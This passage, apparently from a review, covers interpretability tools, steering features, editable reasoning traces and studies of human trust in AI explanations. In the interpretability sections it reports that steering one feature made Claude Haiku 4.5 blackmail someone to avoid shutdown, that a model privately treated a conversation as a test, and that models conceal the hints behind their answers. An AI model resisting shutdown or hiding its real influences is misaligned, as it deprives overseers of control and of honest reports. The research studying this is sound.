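|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common in both directions. At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation, but steering had also damaged much of the text. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, although a standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

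The result was clearer with another model, Gemma-2-2B. Turning *down* a feature with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, but raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as before. Someone who moved a "disclaimer" slider down would have had no warning that the voice would also change.

It is not clear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the 50 features in Qwen most closely linked to its answers about itself and found no other fluent example. But steering usually damaged the model's text before it became strong enough to change the style, so this check could easily have missed some switches.

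*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes between input features, which respond to patterns in the text a model reads, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. One input feature in Gemma 2 detects the word "primary". Turning it up a little had no relevant effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. An output feature for hair did not respond to words about hair, but turning it up by the right amount made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

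Few features scored highly on both detecting input and affecting output. Those in early layers mostly detected input, while those in later layers had more effect on output. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest effects on output, steered passages contained about twice as many words related to the intended concept. Steering was still less effective than prompting. On a benchmark covering 500 concepts, steering with these features scored 0.55 at best, while requesting the concept in a prompt scored 1.08. DimSteer's users had good reason to want typed instructions as well as sliders.

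Even features that look almost identical can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both respond to "green" and contexts involving it, in preliminary work at Anthropic reported in *Circuits Updates*. When they suppressed one feature, the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but when asked for the numerical code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

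The team then made ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question. The team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to change the answer. A perfect ranking would score 0 and random guessing 0.5. Using only the texts that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, little better than chance. When the team also gave it the words and later features that each feature was connected to, its score improved to 0.355.

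The difference matters for displays meant to warn about dangerous behaviour. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Strengthening one of them led the model to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, in a test scenario where it normally refuses, but strengthening the others didn't. The other features' connections suggested that they were about discussing desperation, so a warning light based on one of them could come on during a harmless conversation about the subject.

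DimSteer's labels have less of this problem than labels based on input, because they describe differences between the model's own texts. However, they still describe how the drafts varied before steering. Labels based on drafts written at several slider positions would be closer to what users need to know. The trait vectors in the personality chart also come from the model's own answers, but Karny and colleagues did not test the effects of steering with them.

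Testing sliders one at a time would not be enough, because features can have different effects in combination. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three features in Qwen at moderate strength, its recipes and tyre-changing instructions remained intact. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept the structure of the text but filled it with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they steered in random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount. DimSteer also adds its sliders' effects together, so settings that seemed safe individually could cause problems in combination.

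### Translating internal activity into text

Slider labels are limited to a word or two, but other tools describe activations in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, developed at Anthropic, that produced the written descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned earlier. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first learns to turn a list of activations into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the original activations as closely as possible.

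A description therefore has to carry information about the activations, but that information may differ from what the words mean to a human reader. For example, the two copies could come to use particular phrases as a private code, much as concept scores can carry hidden information in a concept bottleneck model. A false detail could also remain in a description if it made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented a conversation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

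In principle, a user could also edit a sentence in such a description, and the second copy would turn the new text into activations to put back into the original model. The user would then need to check the effect on the model's output, as with any other form of steering.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) instead trains a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Anyone with access to the original model can check a text by running the model on it and measuring the activations. The texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held back for testing. They also helped identify the concepts behind steering directions about as well as natural language autoencoders did. But the check only confirms that a text activates a direction. As the two "green" features show, this doesn't establish what changing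 the direction will do.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. In their tests, the new version found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team attributes the growing interest in such tools to newer models' ability to do more of their thinking without writing it down (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore miss more problems.

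Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. The team used to focus on breaking models into parts and fully explaining how the parts work together. It now puts more effort into research that could improve safety now or within 18 months. This research includes investigating cases where models have misbehaved, which often requires working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

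## Finding and correcting errors in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is easier to read than activations, and users can edit it by typing. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a farmer with 15 cows and 23 chickens who sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. To work out how many legs are now on the farm, a model counts 36 for the cows and 62 for the chickens, adds them to get 98, and then adds two more for the farmer. A user who reads the trace can delete the last addition and keep the rest.

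That trace has nine steps, but traces for harder problems are much longer. The 13 traces used to test the software in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 156 sentences. In long traces, the model also backtracks. It tries one approach, writes that it may be wrong, then changes an earlier figure. To check a sentence near the end, a reader has to find the statements it relies on and make sure the model hasn't since revised them.

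Many users can't find and correct errors in a model's written reasoning because they see only a summary of it. Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI summarised the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed it in full. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out the mistake. Even the full reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

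### Splitting a task into editable steps

Before models routinely wrote long reasoning traces, *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) split tasks into several calls to the same model, each using the output of the one before. In one example, which turns blunt criticism of a presentation into friendly advice, the first call lists the problems, the second suggests fixes for each one, and the third writes the advice as a paragraph. Users can edit the problems and suggestions before the next call uses them.

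Twenty people used two interfaces to Google's LaMDA model, one that chained several prompts together and one that used a single prompt. They rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without it. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced each result preferred the chained results in 85% and 80% of comparisons. The improvement may have come from splitting up the task, from people's edits, or from both.

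A model writes a reasoning trace as one continuous text rather than in separate calls, so the software has to divide it into parts that people can edit and then give the edited version back to the model.

### Hippo's tree of topics

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in a prototype called Hippo. Heer, whose argument for shared representations was described earlier, is a co-author. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, writes the reasoning, and GPT-4o arranges it into a tree of topics. If a user asks where to go for spring break, one branch might cover beach destinations, with popular resorts and quieter beaches beneath it. The tree contains R1's full text and grows one branch at a time, so the user can follow it or stop it at any point.

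GPT-4o also marks passages where the user could supply missing information. In one, R1 doesn't know the user's budget and decides to include some cheap options. Hippo pauses there so the user can give their budget or skip the question. An early version paused at every passage, which demanded too much attention. Users were also frustrated at having to answer the same thing twice, so Hippo now leaves out questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

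Users can edit or delete a passage, delete a whole branch, ask for a new version, or add a branch by typing a prompt. Hippo then joins the passages into one text and places it after the original question, between the markers that normally enclose R1's thinking. R1 writes a new answer as if the edited reasoning were its own.

A user can delete a topic from the written reasoning or add one, but neither edit forces the answer to change. If the user deletes a passage about Miami, R1 could still recommend Miami, since the question hasn't changed. A comparison with Miami in another branch would also remain unless the user deleted it too.

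When the user points to a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights related passages in the tree. GPT-4o chooses these passages by comparing meanings. The highlights are therefore an estimate of what the model used rather than a record of it, as are the red underlines in Gehrmann and colleagues' summariser.

### More control, but over what?

Sixteen people used both Hippo and a version that showed the reasoning as ordinary text, which they could also edit. They considered a different dilemma with each. In one dilemma, their parents were struggling to manage money but would resent any help, and in the other, a friend kept eating their food without asking. The table shows some of their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

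| | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | .003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | .004 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | .012 |
| Confidence in their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | .049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | .147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | .267 |

Making the comparison version editable was a good choice, because people would feel more in control of something they could change. But neither dilemma has a right answer, and nobody independently compared the quality of the responses. Pang and colleagues say they don't claim that user feedback made the responses more accurate or more personalised.

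The study also can't separate the effect of the tree from that of Hippo's questions. People rarely edited the tree unless prompted by one of Hippo's questions. With ordinary text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions, and one said they knew they could edit but didn't know where to start. Ordinary text with the same questions might have worked just as well.

One participant told Hippo that their friend tended to gaslight them, and was excited when the response took this into account. The participant could have mentioned it in the original question, as people usually do with a chatbot.

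Seven participants felt more cautious about the response with Hippo, and seven felt less cautious. One participant explained that after working through the reasoning, they trusted the response to match their feedback. That trust may be reasonable for a personal decision, but it would be risky if the feedback contained a mistake.

### Marking the faulty steps

Chen and colleagues focus on finding errors. They first asked nine experienced users to examine a trace containing mistakes. Some users started with the model's plan, others with its key assumptions or with passages where it repeated itself. The users complained that the trace was too long, and several couldn't tell which statements supported which conclusions. To check facts, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew. One wanted a tool that would review every step and flag possible errors.

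The resulting system, ReasonDiag, uses a language model to split a trace into sentences, label what each one does (such as planning or calculating), and pick out claims that can be checked. It links each claim to the earlier ones it depends on, then searches the web for evidence. It also translates the claim and its premises into formal logic so that a program called Z3 can test whether the claim follows.

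Suppose a model has to calculate how many years before 2025 the Hubble Space Telescope launched. It writes that the telescope launched in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so it should pass the logic check. But the telescope launched in 1990, which the web search should show.

ReasonDiag displays a reasoning trace as a row of circles, one per sentence, with suspected errors in red. Red arcs connect each error to later sentences that rely on it. A second view groups the sentences under short summaries and puts a red outline around any that seem correct but depend on a faulty one. Clicking on an error shows the evidence or premises behind the warning. Users can also read the full text, but they can't edit it.

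To test the detector, annotators labelled the errors in the 13 traces. The table compares ReasonDiag, which ran on GPT-5 in this test, with GPT-5 given a simple prompt to judge whether each sentence was wrong.

| | Simple prompt | ReasonDiag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real errors found (recall) | 66% | 80% |
| Share of warnings that were correct (precision) | 43% | 31% |
| F1 score | 0.47 | 0.39 |

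At these rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences in a trace with ten real errors, catching eight of the errors and raising 18 false alarms. The simple prompt would flag about 15 sentences and find six or seven of the errors. False alarms often come in groups, because wrongly flagging one sentence can make every sentence that depends on it look wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, since users can check a warning but would have to search the whole trace for a missed error. This is sensible if users check the warnings, but users who trust them without checking will reject a lot of sound reasoning.

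Sixteen other people used ReasonDiag to examine two faulty traces, one for a maths problem and one for a baseball question. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. In a 97-step trace, one maths student followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. Another participant noticed that the trace first presented a baseball statistic as uncertain and later as fact.

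These examples show how the display can help. But the study doesn't report how many errors people found or how many false warnings they believed, and nobody did the same tasks with plain text. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ReasonDiag helps people more than reading the text alone.

### Reasoning written for people to check

In a standard reasoning trace, a step may rely on anything above it without a reference to the source. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompts the model to write steps that people can check separately. Each step states its goal, premises and result, with references to any earlier steps it uses. Clicking a reference highlights where the information came from. If users find a mistake, they type feedback at that step, and the model rewrites everything after it.

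The new format makes the reasoning about three times as long, because each step repeats information that a standard trace would leave out. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average length rose from 345 to 1,089 tokens on a set of school maths problems. Accuracy hardly changed (95.3% with standard reasoning and 95.9% with the new format).

In a between-subjects experiment, Schröppel excluded about a third of the 122 recruits for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text. Of the remaining 80, 43 saw the full reasoning in the standard format and 37 saw it in the new format. Each participant checked four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong. If they thought an answer was wrong, they gave feedback and the model tried again.

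| | Standard reasoning | Self-contained steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.43 | 5.83 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| Judgement accuracy | 68% | 62% |
| Correction likelihood | 60% | 36% |

The groups did not differ significantly in judgement accuracy (the share of initial answers that people correctly identified as right or wrong), correction likelihood (how often their feedback turned a wrong answer into a right one) or trust. The differences in ease of use and usefulness were significant, but only on a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. On the two-sided test that Schröppel used for judgement and correction, the p-value for usefulness would be about 0.09.

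The correction figures cover only people who correctly recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, which was 24 of the 43 with standard reasoning and 13 of the 37 with the new format of self-contained steps. The difference between the groups could also be chance (p ≈ 0.06 on a chi-squared test), but it gives no reason to think the new format helped people find errors.

Trust was also poorly calibrated, as both groups rated it at about 6 out of 7 even though half the initial answers were wrong. Accepting every answer would have given a judgement accuracy of 50%, and people did only somewhat better.

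### Did people find more errors?

| | Hippo | ReasonDiag | Self-contained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 for the baseball question, a public test set for the maths problem | Llama 3.3 70B |
| How much people could see | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Comparison condition | Editable text | None | Standard reasoning |
| Real errors found | Not measured | Not reported | No significant difference |
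| Right answers after correction | No right answer to find | Users could not make corrections | No significant difference |

All three systems got good ratings, but only the experiment on self-contained steps measured whether people found more real errors and got right answers, and it found no improvement. The ratings for Hippo and ReasonDiag are therefore weak evidence that people would do better with them on problems that have right answers. Since all participants could see the full reasoning, the results may not apply to chatbots that show only summaries.

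Better displays can still help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check solutions to school maths problems. Most of the solutions contained a planted error. One group read plain text. The other groups used interactive displays, made with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that presented the same reasoning as highlighted text, computer code or a diagram. The students couldn't edit any of the displays.

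Students with plain text correctly judged 73.5% of the solutions, while the groups with interactive displays averaged between 80.6% and 85.6%. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The students also had to identify the faulty step, which is a better test. They did so 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram, the most successful display.

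The paper reports the same test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and time taken, so at least some of its overall tests are probably misreported. Separate comparisons between the groups still support the improvement in locating errors. The displays may have worked better than Schröppel's format because they organised the reasoning without tripling its length, but no study has compared the two directly.

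### Making a correction stick

Pointing out a mistake in an ordinary chat doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the model may accept the correction and then repeat the mistake. *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has users edit the faulty step directly. The software emphasises the edit, removes most of the later reasoning, and hides numbers in the unedited parts so the model can't copy them. Another model condenses the result into a hint, which the original model receives with the question in a new conversation.

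The researchers added these steps because models given lightly edited reasoning tended to keep making the same mistakes. Hippo may have the same problem, since it returns the edited reasoning to the model without condensing it.

On 20,000 difficult maths and science questions, the model Qwen-VL-Max initially got 54.2% right. One round of corrections in chat raised this to 65.2%, and one round of direct editing raised it to 74.9%. The model made good use of accurate corrections, but these came from software that had the reference solutions, which most users wouldn't have. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and make up reasons to support it.

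Pather and colleagues do report better answers from real users, with a system that displays the reasoning of Llama 2 70B as a graph and lets users remove or add steps. In a study with 24 participants, accuracy on school maths problems was 91.7% with the graph and 74.8% when people could only read the reasoning or ask for a new solution. Average trust was also higher, at 4.6 out of 5 compared with 2.8. These results would be the best evidence for editing reasoning, but they deserve little weight until someone repeats the study, because the paper omits significance tests, measures of variation and the number of problems each person solved.

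Some edits don't require the user to know the right answer. *VERS* (2026), for example, edits a written description of a model's activations instead of the reasoning itself. In tests without users, adding doubt to this description at an ordinary point in the reasoning made the next paragraph begin with doubt 35.1% of the time, up from 8.8%. A user who suspects a mistake but can't locate it might use such an edit to make the model check its work, though the model could express doubt without finding the error.

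## How visible reasoning and evidence affect trust

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, because readers who see a series of sensible-looking steps may assume that the model has already done the checking they would otherwise do themselves. Tools for editing reasoning don't help a reader who never suspects a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) put known errors into sound reasoning and tested how often people noticed them.

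### Breaking one step at a time

The scenarios came from *Moralise* (2025), a collection of 2,481 images paired with short texts about everyday moral situations. Park and colleagues took 400 of these and had GPT-4 write two step-by-step chains of reasoning for each, one leading to the verdict most people would give and one to the opposite. They read all 800 chains and replaced any that had a gap, a contradiction or an invented detail.

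They then made flawed versions with one error each, usually in a sentence that mattered to the verdict. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a bus, and the clean reasoning is:

1. The woman has put her bag on the seat beside her.
2. Every other seat is taken.
3. An elderly man with a cane is standing in front of her.
4. He can't sit down unless she moves the bag.
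5. Leaving it there is morally unacceptable.

An *omission* deletes a step, such as step 4, and edits the surrounding text to hide the gap. A *contradiction* might change step 4 to "He could easily sit somewhere else", which conflicts with step 2. A *hallucination* adds a plausible detail that isn't in the picture, such as a sign reserving the seat for disabled passengers. The verdict stays the same in each case, so it can be right even though the reasoning is flawed.

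Most readers would fill in the missing step 4 without thinking about it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the omitted steps too obvious to mention, in which case they didn't miss an error.

The participants were 800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw one scenario and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. In the table, a verdict counts as right if it matches the majority's, and trust is rated from 1 to 7.

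| | Right verdict: reported an error | Right verdict: trust | Wrong verdict: reported an error | Wrong verdict: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reasoning | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

Errors in the reasoning lowered trust when the verdict was right, but people still trusted the system more after flawed reasoning for a right verdict than after clean reasoning for a wrong one. Across all participants, trust correlated strongly with agreement (correlation of 0.82). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a system by its conclusion and not by its reasoning. That is partly sensible, because the question was about letting the system make more judgements alone, and a verdict that seems wrong is a good reason to say no even when the reasoning is clean.

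People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong. Disagreement seems to have made them readier to call any reasoning flawed, without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. They reported errors in clean reasoning far more often when the verdict was wrong (27%) than when it was right (4%). The gap in reported errors between contradictory and clean reasoning was 51 percentage points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one. For reasoning with omissions, the gap was 27 points with a right verdict and 21 with a wrong one.

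An error that people missed had almost no effect on their trust. Their average trust rating was 3.12, compared with 3.23 for error-free reasoning and 1.99 among people who noticed the error. Some of the lower trust among those who noticed it may have existed beforehand, since people who are already suspicious of AI may look harder for mistakes.

The study had no group that saw the verdict without any reasoning. It therefore shows that many errors go unnoticed, but not that seeing the reasoning made people more trusting.

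Omissions were also the hardest errors for AI models to find. When Park and colleagues asked six models the same question as the participants, the models detected 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, defining the three kinds of error for a model raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Definitions might also help human readers, including those checking an AI agent's plausible but incomplete plan, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

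### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. They used GPT-4 to add hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident ones such as "definitely" and "clearly", without changing the claims. People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. The drop with confident wording was statistically significant, but trust ratings hardly changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

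These averages seem to cover both flawed and clean reasoning, although the paper describes them as averages for flawed reasoning. The three figures average 46%, close to the 47% average for all eight conditions in the table and well below the 57.5% average for the six flawed ones. So some of the reports that confident wording prevented may have been false alarms. The wording may have made people less willing to object to anything, rather than worse at spotting mistakes.

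### Linking claims to evidence

Readers usually need the source to catch an invented or missing fact, though a careful reader can find a contradiction from the text alone. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that connects a chatbot's answers about research papers to the papers themselves.

Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro breaks each paper into short claims, and the software finds sentences that support them. When the chatbot answers a question, Gemini breaks the answer into claims and looks for equivalent ones in the papers. Clicking on a claim in the answer brings up the matching claim and its evidence. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer includes, and red cards show relevant claims that it leaves out. Omissions were the errors that Park and colleagues' participants missed most often. A bar shows how many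 of the relevant claims the answer covers.

The software finds these matches after the chatbot has answered, so they aren't a faithful record of how it produced the answer. This matters less than it would for a reasoning trace, because whether a paper supports a claim doesn't depend on why the model made it. The matching can still fail. The extraction method recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts. If a claim in the answer has no match, the user can't easily tell whether the chatbot made a mistake or the software missed the relevant passage.

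### Less trust, similar editing

In a within-subjects study, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the answer showed the source passage, much like citations in commercial chatbots. One task was to improve an AI-written draft comparing four papers on Mars exploration, and the other was to improve a draft defending one of those papers against reviewers. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, but which interface they used first varied. Participants had about 20 minutes per task.

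| | Source passages | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | .838 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by about half a point, but people kept roughly as much of the draft. The reliance score is

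1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version),

after removing common words such as "the". If the draft has 160 words left and the user replaces 40 of them, the score is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. Someone who changes nothing scores 1.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that lower trust wasn't enough to change what people did. That fits Lee and See's point that trust is only one influence on reliance, but the evidence is limited. With 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change. The score also measures only how much text people kept, so deleting a false sentence lowers it as much as deleting a true one of the same length. Nobody assessed the quality of the finished texts.

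PaperTrail's cards also checked the chatbot's answers, whereas reliance was measured by comparing versions of the draft. To check a sentence in the draft, participants had to ask the chatbot about it or consult the papers. They could therefore learn that the model was unreliable without finding out which sentences in the draft were wrong.

### Why the editing didn't change

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a complicated interface left people with too little time and attention for editing. Participants' comments support this. More than half mentioned the time limit, many found the system slow (a new question took about 90 seconds), and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". But the time limit was the same for both interfaces, and people rated their workload almost the same. Time pressure therefore better explains why people left most of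 the text unedited than why PaperTrail made no difference.

People may also have distrusted the language model but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about its mistakes. If so, leaving a sentence unchanged would show reliance on the display as much as on the model. The questionnaire asked only about the model, so the study doesn't show whether this happened. That reliance would have been risky, because the cards weren't checking the draft.

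The remaining explanation is that PaperTrail reassured some people and alarmed others, so that their changes cancelled out. This is hard to reconcile with the trust ratings, which were about equally spread out with both interfaces (standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.22). Reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the simpler interface), and their correlation with trust was 0.06 instead of 0.57.

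Lack of time has the most direct support of the three explanations. Giving people more time and putting the cards on the draft itself would show whether they act on their doubts when doing so is easier.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A reasoning trace may also omit what determined the answer, which is a problem for anyone checking it. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 38% of the medical AI papers and 63% of the autonomous systems papers it reviewed treated chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

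A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and at every step its activations can depend on anything in the prompt. The written steps affect the answer because they become part of the model's input. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the written steps may not include every influence. A model might reach an answer through a shortcut and still write an ordinary-looking derivation.

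To test whether a model's visible reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models often followed hints to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) reports more than 9,000 tests with hints and also finds that models systematically underreport them.

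In a 2025 experiment with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 was selective about which hints it reported. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, so these hints seem to have affected its work even though it rarely mentioned them. R1's high rate for harmful hints doesn't necessarily conflict with the Anthropic result, because a model may mention a hint to reject it.

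Suppose R1 uses a hint to solve a puzzle but doesn't mention the hint in its written reasoning. The answer is right, and every written step may be right too, so a reader has no reason to object. But the reader may conclude that R1 can solve such puzzles unaided and trust it with the next one, which has no hint.

A user who checks only a model's written reasoning can find false statements and steps that don't follow, but not influences that the reasoning leaves out. To look for those, they have to change the input. For example, someone who wrote "I think it's B" and received a persuasive argument for B could ask again in a new conversation without giving an opinion. If the answer changes, the opinion probably mattered, even if the reasoning didn't mention it. Repeating the question a few times would help rule out chance.

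### When lower trust is the right response

Visible steps still let readers find errors they couldn't detect from the verdict alone. About half of Park and colleagues' participants noticed the contradictions and hallucinations even when the verdict was right. Better presentation can also help, as the diagram did for students checking maths solutions in the experiment described earlier.

Evidence that people can check may be more useful than an explanation they can only read. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The comparison interface in the PaperTrail study already provided sources, so that study measured only what the claim cards added.

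The fall in trust with PaperTrail may also have been justified. Participants often criticised the model's output, and one compared it to the work of "an eighth grader". If the cards revealed real gaps in the answers, the lower trust rating of 3.68 may have been more accurate than 4.22. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the answers were, so we can't tell whether the fall was justified. A follow-up could put known errors into the draft, as Park and colleagues did with moral reasoning, and count how many of those errors participants removed and how many correct statements they also deleted.

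## Editing an AI agent's plan before it acts

AI agents can book flights and transfer money, so their mistakes can be expensive or impossible to undo. In a plan-then-execute design, a language model first writes a numbered list of steps, and the user can edit the list before the agent acts. Deleting a step has a more direct effect than deleting a sentence from the model's written reasoning, because the software carries out only the steps that remain.

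*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this design with 248 people. The paper likened editing a plan to debugging, and predicted that editing would make people more critical and so better at judging which plans to trust. Editing had no such effect, and on average people's edits made the plans slightly worse.

### From steps to actions

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. In one task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. The agent's plan had three main steps:

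1. Set the alarm for every weekday.
2. Cancel the Thursday alarm.
3. Set the new alarm time.

Numbered details beneath each step (1.1, 1.2) gave the times and days. Users could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one main step into two. The agent then turned each main step into one action, which is a command with its settings filled in, such as creating an alarm for 20:00 on Thursdays. If a main step described two actions, the agent carried out only one.

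Users who took part in execution saw each action before it ran. They could approve it, type feedback to get a new proposal, or choose a different action from a list and fill in its settings themselves. If they didn't like the result, they could have the agent try the step again.

The agent's actions only partly follow the plan, because a language model has to translate each step into an action. Of 717 cases where the plan had the highest quality rating, 235 still ended in a wrong result.

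### Four groups and six tasks

In this between-subjects experiment, some people could edit the agent's plan, some could check its actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six tasks in random order. The agent's plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair were flawed. Its plans for setting alarms, booking flights and organising a trip were correct. The actions were simulated, but participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

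He et al. rated the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. The table shows averages over the six tasks.

| | Neither | Checking actions | Editing plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
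| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The groups did not differ significantly in correct results overall. Editing significantly lowered plan quality, although three of the six plans already had the top rating and couldn't be improved. Of the three flawed plans, editing significantly improved the currency exchange plan and significantly worsened the repair plan.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could check actions, 114 stepped in at least once. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions increased effort. People were less confident about whichever stage they could change. Their scores on a general trust questionnaire did not differ significantly.

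### Scoring trust in a plan

After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. He and colleagues turned the answer into a score for calibrated trust:

*CT* = **1**(trusted, quality = 5) + **1**(not trusted, quality < 5).

Each **1** equals one if both conditions in its brackets hold and zero if either fails. A person therefore scores 1 for trusting a top-rated plan or distrusting any other plan, and 0 otherwise.

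Suppose Maya can't edit the plans. The three flawed plans are rated 2, 3 and 3, and the other three are each rated 5. If she trusts all six, she scores 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, an average of 0.5. She would also average 0.5 if she trusted none of them or tossed a coin for each one.

The real participants behaved much like Maya when she trusts everything. Judging from the task-by-task scores, the two groups who couldn't edit trusted about 87% of both the flawed plans and the correct ones, so their trust had almost nothing to do with whether the plan was good. One participant, who found planning difficult, wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

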